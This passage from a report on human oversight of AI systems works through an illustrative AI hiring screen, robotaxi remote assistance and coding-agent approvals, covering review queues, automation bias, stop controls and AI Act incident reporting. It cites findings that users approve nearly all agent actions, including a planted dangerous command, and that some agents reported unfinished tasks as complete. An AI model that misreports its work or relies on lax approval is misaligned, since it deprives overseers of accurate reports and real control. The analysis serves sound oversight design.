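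Suppose the screen in the hiring example explains that an applicant's score is low because they gave no example of teamwork. That may accurately describe how the scoring module worked, but if the recogniser lost the example, the explanation is wrong about the applicant, and it sounds more convincing than a bare score of 41. An explanation that points to the relevant minute of the recording is safer because the manager can check it. On this evidence, the screen should include explanations only where they make such checks quicker, and an employer should not count them as a safeguard in themselves.

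### Automation bias and alert fatigue

An experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that reviewers miss errors partly because of the task and the display, not only because they are lazy or gullible. The researchers asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview, which left less than 50 seconds per CV. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and memberships to signal race.

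Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Experience with hiring or AI made no difference in an exploratory analysis, and neither did participants' beliefs or unconscious associations about race and status. Their opinion of the AI's quality did make a difference, but they sometimes followed recommendations they thought were poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

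Compliance here was far higher than Gaudeul and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that the CVs were equally good, so nothing in them contradicted the AI, whereas the professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education and income. A recruiter who has to choose quickly among similar candidates may use a recommendation to break the tie. This makes automation bias most likely when the reviewer sees nothing else on the screen to base a decision on.

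Asking reviewers whether they trust the system does not reliably reveal the problem. The review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found that when people report less trust in a system, they do not consistently change how much they rely on it. A short course is not enough to prevent the problem either. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers concluded good AI and brief training do not ensure safe use in places such as hospitals.

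Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because so many of them are useless. According to Relias Media's *Improve Clinical Decision Support to Alleviate Frustration*, clinicians routinely dismiss the pop-ups in electronic health records and may ignore useful ones as a result. In the hiring example, only about 30% of alerts are real, so a manager who has learned from experience to dismiss every alert without looking is right about 70% of the time but misses every real one.

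Improving the AI can make this worse. Suppose the provider reduces serious scoring errors from 5% to 1% and the warning tool stays the same. The tool would then flag 40 real errors and 495 sound scores a month, so only one alert in 13 would be real. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a related argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. The hiring manager would see one serious error a month instead of five, and could easily conclude that looking for it was a waste of time.

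A useful warning therefore has to be rare, specific and quick to check. It also matters whether the warning points to a problem or proposes an answer. Knowledge at Wharton describes a chess experiment with two types of AI help. Attention signals mark a moment as important, and action signals give the best move. In a review tool, "Transcript unreliable, listen to answer 2" is an attention signal, while "Suggested score: 58" is an action signal. If the tool is wrong, a manager who accepts the suggested score replaces one doubtful number with another.

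### Earlier cases

A history of similar cases helps the manager judge how often a particular warning is justified. People interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said they lacked this kind of information and could not judge how their decisions had turned out without feedback on their own and the AI's performance.

Reassessments by a second person are better evidence of how often scores with a given warning are wrong than records of what managers did with those scores. If managers set aside 3 of the last 10, they may have kept the other 7 because the scores were sound or because the managers were too busy to check. Showing that figure to the next manager could encourage them to accept scores unchecked too. Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Three errors in 10 reassessed interviews are compatible with a true error rate between about 7% and 65%, while 12 in 40 narrow the range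 to about 17% to 47%.

The definition of "similar" also matters. Comparing recordings with similar audio can reveal a fault in the system, but a manager who compares applicants with similar backgrounds may end up judging one person by the results of others.

### A recruiter and a remote vehicle overseer

A recruiter may have only minutes per applicant, but the applicant's file stays the same until the recruiter opens it. Langer and colleagues report how a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar analysed a different problem, the remote oversight of driverless vehicles. The overseer is responsible for vehicles in a defined area but does not watch them continuously. A vehicle handles time-critical decisions itself and sends a request when it meets a critical situation, which interrupts whatever the overseer is doing.

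The group concluded that, before taking over, the overseer needs to know the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible actions. Suppose a shuttle bus has stopped in front of a fallen branch. Its location determines which roads and traffic rules are relevant, and its type determines whether it can fit down a side street. The overseer can use the reason for the request to choose the right camera. With a short list of actions, such as waiting, taking another route or sending a crew, the overseer does not have to devise a plan while still working out where the bus is.

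The reason and the list of actions can mislead, because they may come from the same software that got stuck. If the software has mistaken a police officer directing traffic for an obstacle, the screen might offer a detour when the bus should follow the officer's signals. A live view beside the summary would let the overseer notice the mistake, but to act on it they must also be able to reject all the listed actions.

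Requests can also overlap. If 40 vehicles each send a request every four hours and a request takes three minutes to resolve, a single overseer is busy half the time, and about half of new requests arrive while another is open. The screen therefore has to rank requests by urgency as well as describe them, because a bus stopped on a level crossing needs help sooner than one in a car park.

These recommendations come from expert discussion, not experiments, but they explain why one design cannot serve both jobs. The remote overseer knows that something is wrong and needs to understand the situation quickly, while the recruiter understands the situation but usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. The recruiter also has an easy safe state, leaving the application undecided, but the working group questioned whether a vehicle always has a safe state.

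### The hiring screen, element by element

The hiring manager's screen could look like this. The figures are illustrative. The design is an inference from the evidence above, and researchers have not tested it as a whole.

| Element | What the manager sees | Judgement it supports | Protection against misleading the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The applicant's name and vacancy beside the recording, which opens with the applicant stating their name | Do these answers belong to this person? | The manager hears the name instead of relying on a label |
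| Answers | The recording, with the transcript beside it and doubtful passages marked | What did the applicant say? | Each marked passage plays with one click, and the full recording stays available |
| Confidence | "Transcript reliability: low", with the estimated word error rate of 22% one click away | How far can I rely on this transcript? | The label names the transcript, so the manager does not mistake it for confidence in the score |
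| Warning | "Listen to answers 2 and 4 before deciding", only when the estimate exceeds 15% | Does this score need checking? | No warning appears on other interviews, and the text does not suggest a new score |
| Known limit | "Above 15% word errors, scores start to diverge from those based on human transcripts" | Why might this score be wrong? | It appears only with the warning |
| Score | 41, hidden on flagged interviews until the manager has played the marked passages | How does the system's assessment compare with mine? | The manager forms a view before seeing the number |
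| Explanation | Links to the passages that lowered the score most | Did the system misunderstand something? | Every reason leads back to the recording |
| Earlier cases | "12 of 40 reassessed interviews with this warning had seriously wrong scores" | How often is this warning justified? | The figure comes from reassessments, not from other managers' overrides |
| Actions | Keep the score, set it aside or correct the transcript, with a reason for each | What should happen now? | All three take the same number of clicks, and the screen confirms the result |

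Hiding the score is the most debatable element. It makes the manager's view more independent, which reduces correlation neglect, but slows the manager down and might be irritating. Hiding it only for flagged interviews limits both drawbacks. A manager with 100 applicants a month would see about 14 warnings, of which about four would be real. Checking the marked passages would take five minutes per interview, or a little over an hour a month. Playing all 14 recordings in full would take more than four and a half hours, and playing all 100 would take 33.

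The screen leaves out the software version, the fairness measures and the daily averages, which belong on the technician's dashboard. It also has no button for accepting all the scores at once. For the 86 or so interviews without a warning, the manager sees the score immediately and can open the recording at any time. The warning tool misses one serious error in five, so about one of those 86 scores will still be badly wrong.

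## Organising review: order, thresholds, staffing and the power to stop

A good review screen helps only the applicants whose scores someone checks. The employer must also choose which of the 5,000 monthly interviews to review, find enough people to review them, and decide who may stop the system. Suppose a review takes 12 minutes, with five to play the doubtful passages and seven to assess the answers and record a reason. This and the other hiring figures below are illustrative.

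### Four ways to organise review

Reviewers can approve every score before anyone uses it, check only the scores that a warning tool flags, check a random sample, or check a score when an applicant asks. The table assumes, as before, that reviewers recognise 70% of the seriously wrong scores they examine. In the last row, 100 applicants ask for a review and 30 of them have a seriously wrong score.

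| Workflow | Reviews a month | Hours | Serious errors corrected, out of 250 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every score | 5,000 | 1,000 | 175 | Errors that look plausible, and more of them as reviewers tire |
| Review flagged scores | 675 | 135 | 140 | Every error the tool does not flag |
| Review a random sample | 675 | 135 | About 24 | Nearly every error outside the sample |
| Review on request | 100 | 20 | 21 | Errors that applicants do not suspect or report |

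Requiring human approval for every case takes 865 more hours than reviewing the alerts and corrects 35 more errors, or about 25 hours per additional error. This estimate is optimistic, because few people stay alert through 5,000 cases when 95% of them are fine.

Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it gives the employer an unbiased estimate of the error rate and a chance of finding unforeseen faults, so a small sample is worth reviewing alongside the alerts. Requests take little work to handle, but applicants will make them only if they know that software transcribed their answers.

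Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person must notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person must also leave good outputs alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would separately. Reviewers of the 675 alerts detect errors, but they also set aside 95 sound scores, so they may not achieve synergy.

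When a system can hand over to a person by requesting help, it has to detect that it needs help, and the person has to give the right answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that US investigators found that a driverless Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

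### Judging before or after seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a score of 41 before hearing the answers may listen for reasons to agree with it. Recording a provisional judgement first prevents this, but it can also make people too ready to disagree. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

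In signal detection terms, this order may change how readily people object to an output without improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. It therefore makes most sense where errors are common. About 30% of the flagged scores are seriously wrong, compared with about 1% of the unflagged ones, so asking for a provisional judgement on every interview would mostly produce unjustified overrides.

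The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An employer that uses this order should not leave second opinions to the reviewer's discretion. The software could store the reviewer's provisional score and send the interview to a colleague if that score differs from the system's by more than, say, 20 points.

### When a second reviewer helps

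The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whose judgement decides the outcome when the two disagree. Suppose that each reviewer recognises 70% of the real errors among the 675 alerts and wrongly doubts 20% of the sound scores, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for setting a score aside | Errors corrected | Sound scores set aside | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 140 | 95 | 135 |
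| Either of two reviewers is enough | 182 | 171 | 223 |
| Both reviewers must agree | 98 | 19 | 182 |

Under the "either" rule, the second reviewer examines only the 440 alerts that the first dismissed. This takes 88 hours and corrects 42 more errors, whereas spending the same time on unflagged interviews would correct about four. The "both" rule corrects fewer errors than a single reviewer, so an employer that required a second signature for every override would leave more of the system's errors in place.

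Requiring agreement makes more sense when the action itself could do serious harm. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But if the second person also confirms half of the false matches that the first confirmed, perhaps because the images are blurred, one in twenty gets through.

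The Act does little to secure that independence beyond the word "separately". Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, the two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to someone's detention.

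### Setting the threshold

The employer can shorten the queue by making the warning tool less sensitive to doubtful transcripts. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 60% of the serious errors and 3% of the other scores. The tool's d′ is still about 2.1, but it produces about 293 alerts a month instead of 675, and reviewing them takes 59 hours instead of 135. About half of the alerts now flag serious errors, but they catch only 150 of these errors instead of 200.

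If reviewers still recognise 70% of the real errors, they correct 105 instead of 140. The employer saves 76 hours and leaves 35 more applicants with a seriously wrong score, so each of those corrections would have taken a little over two hours of review. These figures let a compliance officer discuss and record a decision that an engineer could otherwise make unnoticed by adjusting the threshold to clear a backlog.

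A better mix of alerts might make reviewers more attentive and recover some of the loss. But reviewers would have to recognise 93% of the flagged errors to correct 140 again, and closer attention would not help the 50 applicants whose errors the tool no longer flags.

### Staffing the queue

If one person has 120 hours a month for reviews, the employer can compare the work with the time available:

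| Situation | Alerts or reviews | Hours | Load on one reviewer | Load on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 293 | 59 | 49% | 24% |
| Original threshold | 675 | 135 | 113% | 56% |
| Original threshold, when false alarms double | 1,150 | 230 | 192% | 96% |
| Every interview | 5,000 | 1,000 | 833% | 417% |

At the original threshold, a single reviewer completes 600 alerts a month and falls another 75 behind. After four months, 300 alerts are waiting and a new one waits about two weeks for review, by which time the employer may have filled the vacancy.

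Queues become slow before they reach 100%. In the simplest model, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the load. With 12-minute reviews, the wait is about 11 minutes at a load of 49%, nearly two hours at 90% and almost four at 95%. An applicant can easily wait four hours, but the passengers of a stopped vehicle cannot.

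The third situation in the table could arise after a change of recording platform that makes the audio worse. Alerts would surge just when the employer most needed careful reviews. The queue can also stay short while the reviews get worse. One person could clear all 675 alerts in 120 hours by spending less than 11 minutes on each, so a supervisor has to monitor review times as well as the backlog.

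If 50 hiring managers shared the alerts, each would spend only 2.7 hours a month reviewing them. This would avoid a central queue, but each manager would see about 14 alerts and learn little from them. A small central team would see the same fault many times and have no vacancy of its own to fill, but the employer would have to arrange cover when team members are ill or on holiday.

### What happened to the robotaxi queue

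Robotaxi companies use request-based review on a large scale. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote worker, whose advice it can reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, so the ratio may have changed.

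According to Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Goldman Sachs puts the industry's ratio much lower, at six vehicles per remote operations worker now and 26 by 2035. Part of the gap could come from counting employees instead of people on duty. Covering one post around the clock takes at least four people, so Waymo's 70 posts would need nearly 300 employees, or one for every ten vehicles.

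Neither ratio shows how busy the workers are, because that also depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each one takes. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. If one worker covers 43 cars and each car sends one 30-second request an hour, the worker is busy 36% of the time. If a citywide problem makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the load rises to 215% of the worker's time.

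Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

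Waymo's remedy includes giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also weakens a check that the company introduced out of caution. Zoox says in a letter published with Interiano's (2026) *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that it monitors the workload of its remote staff in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. An employer could similarly postpone decisions on some vacancies until its reviewers catch up.

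### Override, stop and safe state

An override changes one output, while a stop halts the whole system. Article 14(4) requires that the system halt in a safe state. In the hiring example, only the technician and the compliance officer can stop the scoring module, so a manager who is the first to notice a fault needs either a quick way to reach one of them or permission to pause scoring for their own vacancy.

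A safe state for hiring would keep the recordings available, hide the doubtful scores and prevent any rejection from going out. The employer also has to decide in advance what happens to applications already in progress:

| Application when scoring stops | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| Recorded but not scored | Assigns a person to assess it, or extends the deadline |
| Scored but undecided | Hides the score and assigns a person to assess the recording |
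| Rejected, but message not sent | Holds the message until someone has reviewed the case |
| Rejected and informed | Checks whether the faulty version produced the score, and reopens the application if it did |

Assessing everyone by hand would take far more people than reviewing alerts. At half an hour per interview, the 227 that arrive each working day would need about 113 hours of work, or some 21 reviewers. The technician will hesitate to stop scoring if the only option is to stop all of it. The employer could also let the technician restore the previous version of the speech recogniser, or suspend scoring only for recordings with poor audio.

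Stopping can also create work and danger, and a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a hundred at once. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, fallback systems brought Pony.ai's robotaxis to the roadside. Wong describes an operator who spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers. In San Francisco, Stanford CIS noted, some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so clearing them could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a remote assistance system that treats every vehicle separately.

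The default when nobody responds matters as much as who has the power to stop the system. Interiano, an executive at the driverless-truck company Aurora, says that if no remote specialist answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The equivalent in hiring is to keep an application open until someone answers the alert. If rejections go out automatically after three days, a backlog means that applicants are rejected without anyone checking the decision.

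The rule for restarting should be stricter than the rule for stopping, because a premature restart repeats the harm, while an unnecessary stop may delay applicants by a day. The technician could be allowed to stop the module without anyone's approval, but need the compliance officer's agreement and a sample of correctly scored interviews before turning it back on.

### Penalties for overriding

The authority to override an AI system means little if using it harms the overseer. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system while "the systems penalize exactly that person". The piece offers little evidence of how common this is, but hiring shows how it could happen. A manager who accepts a wrong score can blame the software, while one who overrides it spends 12 minutes, has to give a reason and takes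 the blame if the new employee does badly.

Targets can have the same effect. Reviewers in the running example set aside 235 of the 675 flagged scores, or 35%. If the employer capped overrides at 10% of flagged scores, reviewers could set aside only 67. Even if all 67 were errors, they would have to leave in place 73 of the 140 errors they had recognised.

Judging reviewers on a sample of their decisions, including the scores they accepted, avoids rewarding either habit. Speed targets weaken that protection. Waymo told Senator Markey that it measures its remote workers on both correctness and handling time. If a worker makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they retrain. Retraining may prevent a repeat, but a worker who fears losing certification has a reason not to report a mistake. Aurora says it forbids retaliation against employees who report fatigue or safety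 concerns.

Heavy workloads also tempt reviewers to let AI do the checking. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An employer that pays reviewers per case should expect some of them to use AI in the same way.

### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers who always have AI support may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

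Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the change. It also does not show whether the effect lasts. But the doctors were experienced, and the possible loss appeared within months.

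A hiring manager could similarly lose the habit of assessing answers independently, although nobody has shown that the effect carries over to hiring. The random sample is a precaution that takes little time. If reviewers assess 50 interviews a month without seeing the scores, at half an hour each, they spend 25 hours. The alerts bring the total to 160 hours, or 67% of two reviewers' time. The sample keeps the reviewers in practice and gives the employer independent assessments to compare with the system's.

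Practice matters more as the system improves, because the cases that still reach people are the unusual ones. According to Wong, Pony.ai trains new remote operators for about a month, and then an experienced colleague typically supervises them one-to-one for six months.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent multiplies the number of things to approve. If a recruiting agent took eight actions per applicant, it would generate 40,000 approval requests a month. Spending 15 seconds on each, with no time to open a recording, would take 167 hours, longer than a proper review of all 675 alerts.

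The best published figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

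An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total to 943. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The shortfall suggests that some commands were hard for both.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on a long series of routine approvals. The company made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people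 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Experienced users had already been moving away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing approval of each step with monitoring. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and they come from one company's product, used mostly for software.

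Whether people review plans or individual actions may matter more than how often they review. Users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Some of those rejections will reflect preferences rather than errors, but a plan at least shows users what the actions are meant to achieve.

### Setting limits in advance

Some harm appears only across many actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar, but the refusals fall disproportionately on students who ask for supervision. A reviewer approving refusals one at a time would not see the problem, and reviewing the pattern at the end of term would be too late for the students.

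They propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets the terms of the agent's work before it starts, inspects the results and revises the terms. The terms have four parts, which could look like this for the recruiting agent:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Invite ten suitable applicants by Friday, and put fair treatment before speed |
| Limits of authority | Read recordings and draft messages, but never send a rejection |
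| Considerations | Applicants should not lose out because of poor audio |
| Escalation triggers | Stop and alert the manager if a score is missing or the estimated word error rate exceeds 15% |

The third part matters because no list of rules covers every case. The fourth involves people again while the agent is working, so Baum and colleagues present their approach as a supplement to live intervention. Training can make the agent responsive to the terms, while separate software enforces the limits, for example by withholding access to the function that sends rejections. That protection does not depend on the agent interpreting an instruction correctly.

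Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee everything and rely on inspection to expose gaps, so some applicants may suffer from a gap before anyone closes it. Limits set in advance therefore suit reversible actions, such as drafting an invitation, better than irreversible ones, such as a rejection, which may make the applicant miss another opportunity that same day.

The paperwork can also create an illusion of control. A manager might approve a well-written set of terms and never read the agent's record again. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach makes such neglect easier to identify but does not prevent it. The approach also takes time, because someone has to read the records and revise the terms, and producing more explanations than anyone could read would not count as inspection.

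An agent may also fail to keep to the terms. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents that found eleven types of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. They argue that organisations should postpone a high-risk deployment if they cannot make the agent follow and record its terms adequately. That is a demanding standard, and their paper is a philosophical argument that does not test how often current agents would meet it.

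They consider the approach compatible with Article 14. In their view, inspecting an agent's record corresponds to the duty to enable monitoring, and the escalation triggers correspond to the powers to override and stop. This match is plausible only if the triggers work and a person is available to respond. Even carefully written terms from the employer would not satisfy Article 14(4)(e) without a working stop control.

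Their account also assumes one person in charge of the agent, but the hiring case has at least three. The manager might tell the agent to send ten invitations on the same day that the compliance officer suspends them. The employer has to decide beforehand whose instruction prevails and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

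## Passing problems between reviewers, engineers, compliance staff and authorities

An overseer who sets aside a score or stops the scoring module protects some applicants but usually cannot fix the cause. The hiring manager does not see other managers' applicants, the technician cannot retrain the provider's model, and the compliance officer relies largely on what others report. They have to escalate the problem to someone with more information or authority.

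### One fault, from the hiring manager to the provider and back

Suppose the provider updates the speech recogniser, and the new version misses far more words when a non-native English speaker has poor audio. If one applicant in six is a non-native speaker and a quarter of those have poor audio, the fault affects nine or ten people each working day, or about 140 over three weeks.

In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues documented, the manager reports individual problems to the technician and the compliance officer. The technician reports group-level problems to the other two, and the compliance officer reports serious fairness problems to the manager and the technician. The case includes no deadlines, acknowledgements or messages to the provider. The path below adds them. Its triggers and deadlines are illustrative, except for the 24-hour limit on reporting a serious incident, which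 comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| Message | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Who acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager to technician | Three scores set aside in a week because of unreliable transcripts | Case numbers, examples of lost words, any rejections already sent | Same working day | Technician, within one working day |
| Technician to compliance officer, with a warning to all managers | Transcription errors for one group outside the agreed limits | Groups compared, sample sizes, start date, software versions, number of applicants affected | Same day as the technician confirms the pattern | Compliance officer, the same day |
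| Compliance officer to provider, then to the authority | A risk to applicants' rights, or a serious incident | The technician's findings, the officer's judgement, open questions, whether scoring has stopped | 24 hours for a serious incident | A named contact at each, within 24 hours |
| Provider to this employer and its other customers | A confirmed fault | Cause, affected versions and dates, correction, test results, advice on past scores | Cause within five working days, correction once tested | Each customer's technician |
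| Technician to hiring manager | A correction that works on the employer's own recordings | Applicants to reassess, what has changed, whether the manager's report was right | Before scoring resumes | Hiring manager, after the reassessments |

The manager's trigger has to be low enough to catch a fault but high enough that the technician doesn't get too many reports. Reviewers set aside 235 scores in a normal month, which is about one a week per manager if there are 50 managers. With a trigger of three a week, about one manager in ten would reach it by chance each week, so the technician would receive about five reports a week when nothing has changed. A trigger of five would cut these to about one a month, but most managers would never reach it even during a real fault.

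The technician should therefore also count set-aside scores across all managers. The normal total is about 54 a week, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the faulty update causes serious errors for the roughly 47 applicants it affects each week, and the warning tool and managers catch 56% of them as before, the total rises to about 80, a large enough increase for the technician to notice even if no manager has sent a report.

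The technician can confirm the pattern in a day or two with the small transcript check described earlier, but verifying the scores would take weeks. The message should therefore state that the transcripts are wrong and that the effect on scores is still unknown.

The compliance officer then judges whether this is discrimination. The system does not use ethnic origin, but the EU's Racial Equality Directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without objective justification. First language often overlaps with ethnic origin but is not the same thing. The officer needs to know whether the affected applicants received fewer invitations, whether they mostly belong to particular ethnic groups, and whether the employer could justify the difference. A difference caused by a transcription fault would be hard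 to justify because it is unrelated to applicants' ability to do the job. If poor audio had harmed everyone equally, the scores would still be unfair, but the officer might classify the problem as a quality fault rather than discrimination.

The provider might correct the recogniser by retraining it or restoring the old version. Before scoring resumes, the technician should run the affected recordings through the corrected version, because the provider's test recordings may be clearer than the employer's.

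The last message is the easiest to forget, and the articles discussed below do not require it. Without it, the manager does not know which rejected applicants to reconsider and may conclude that reporting problems is pointless.

Acknowledgements matter because the path has five messages. If one message in twenty goes unread, all five are read only 77% of the time. If each sender who gets no acknowledgement resends the message once, with the same chance of success, this rises to almost 99%.

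### The legal routes

Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces, gives the employer three duties with different triggers:

- It must monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider for the provider's own monitoring.
- If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and suspend use.
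- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The employer must therefore suspend use once it reasonably suspects discrimination, even if nobody has proved it. In the example, the technician's findings may be enough, so the compliance officer should stop the scoring before settling the legal classification. Because the duty refers to use "as instructed", an employer that ignored the provider's warning about poor audio could argue that the duty does not apply. Accepting that argument would reward carelessness, and applicants need the same protection whether or not the employer followed the instructions.

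The provider must have a system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life, including data from deployers (*Article 72*). Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the product interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal that a new speech recogniser no longer suits an old scoring model. The original Act required a binding template for the monitoring plan. Steptoe reports that the July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the high-risk duties apply to hiring.

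According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities. A hiring manager who reports a fault can therefore help protect applicants at other companies where nobody noticed it.

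Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets these outer limits:

| Event | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

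These are maximums, and in most cases the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the period starts when the employer becomes aware and the compliance officer takes ten days to write to the provider, the provider has only five left. The officer's message should therefore include the date the employer found out.

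The employer may have to report the incident itself if it cannot reach the provider. In its draft guidance, the European Commission considers the provider unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the public bodies that protect them.

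Who receives the report can depend on who developed the model inside the product. Steptoe explains that the European AI Office now has exclusive powers over most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. A report about the interview tool may therefore go to the AI Office if the tool's provider built its own model, but normally goes to a national authority if the provider bought the model from another company. An employer can ask who developed the model when buying the tool.

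### Does a bad transcript count as a serious incident?

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized many terms in the definition as vague or undefined. In its draft guidance, the Commission counts only those infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

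Under the draft, a case can meet the definition even if a person made the final decision, because indirect causes count. For example, a wrong analysis of a medical image might lead a doctor to make a harmful decision. A misleading score that leads a hiring manager to reject someone seems similar. A system also malfunctions if it fails to perform as stated in its technical documentation, although the employer usually has to rely on the figures in the instructions for use.

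Scale is harder to judge because the Commission gives no number. One applicant rejected because of a bad transcript would probably not count as a serious incident, and 140 at one employer might or might not. But if 40 similar employers use the same version, the fault may have affected 5,600 people, and only the provider can add up the reports. An employer should therefore tell the provider about a pattern even when its own figures look too small for a serious incident.

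### Fixing the fault without destroying the evidence

A provider that learns of a bad update will want to replace it quickly. But under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Taylor Wessing (2025) calls this a crucial point. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs among the changes to consider.

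In the hiring example, the employer can stop using the scores immediately without altering the system. The provider can save the faulty recogniser, its settings and the logs, notify the authority, and then release the correction. This prohibition applies to the provider, but the employer's technician should take the same care before restoring an earlier version. If the software runs on the provider's servers, one update could erase the faulty version for every customer, so the contract should require the provider to keep a copy.

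### A mismatch in the dates

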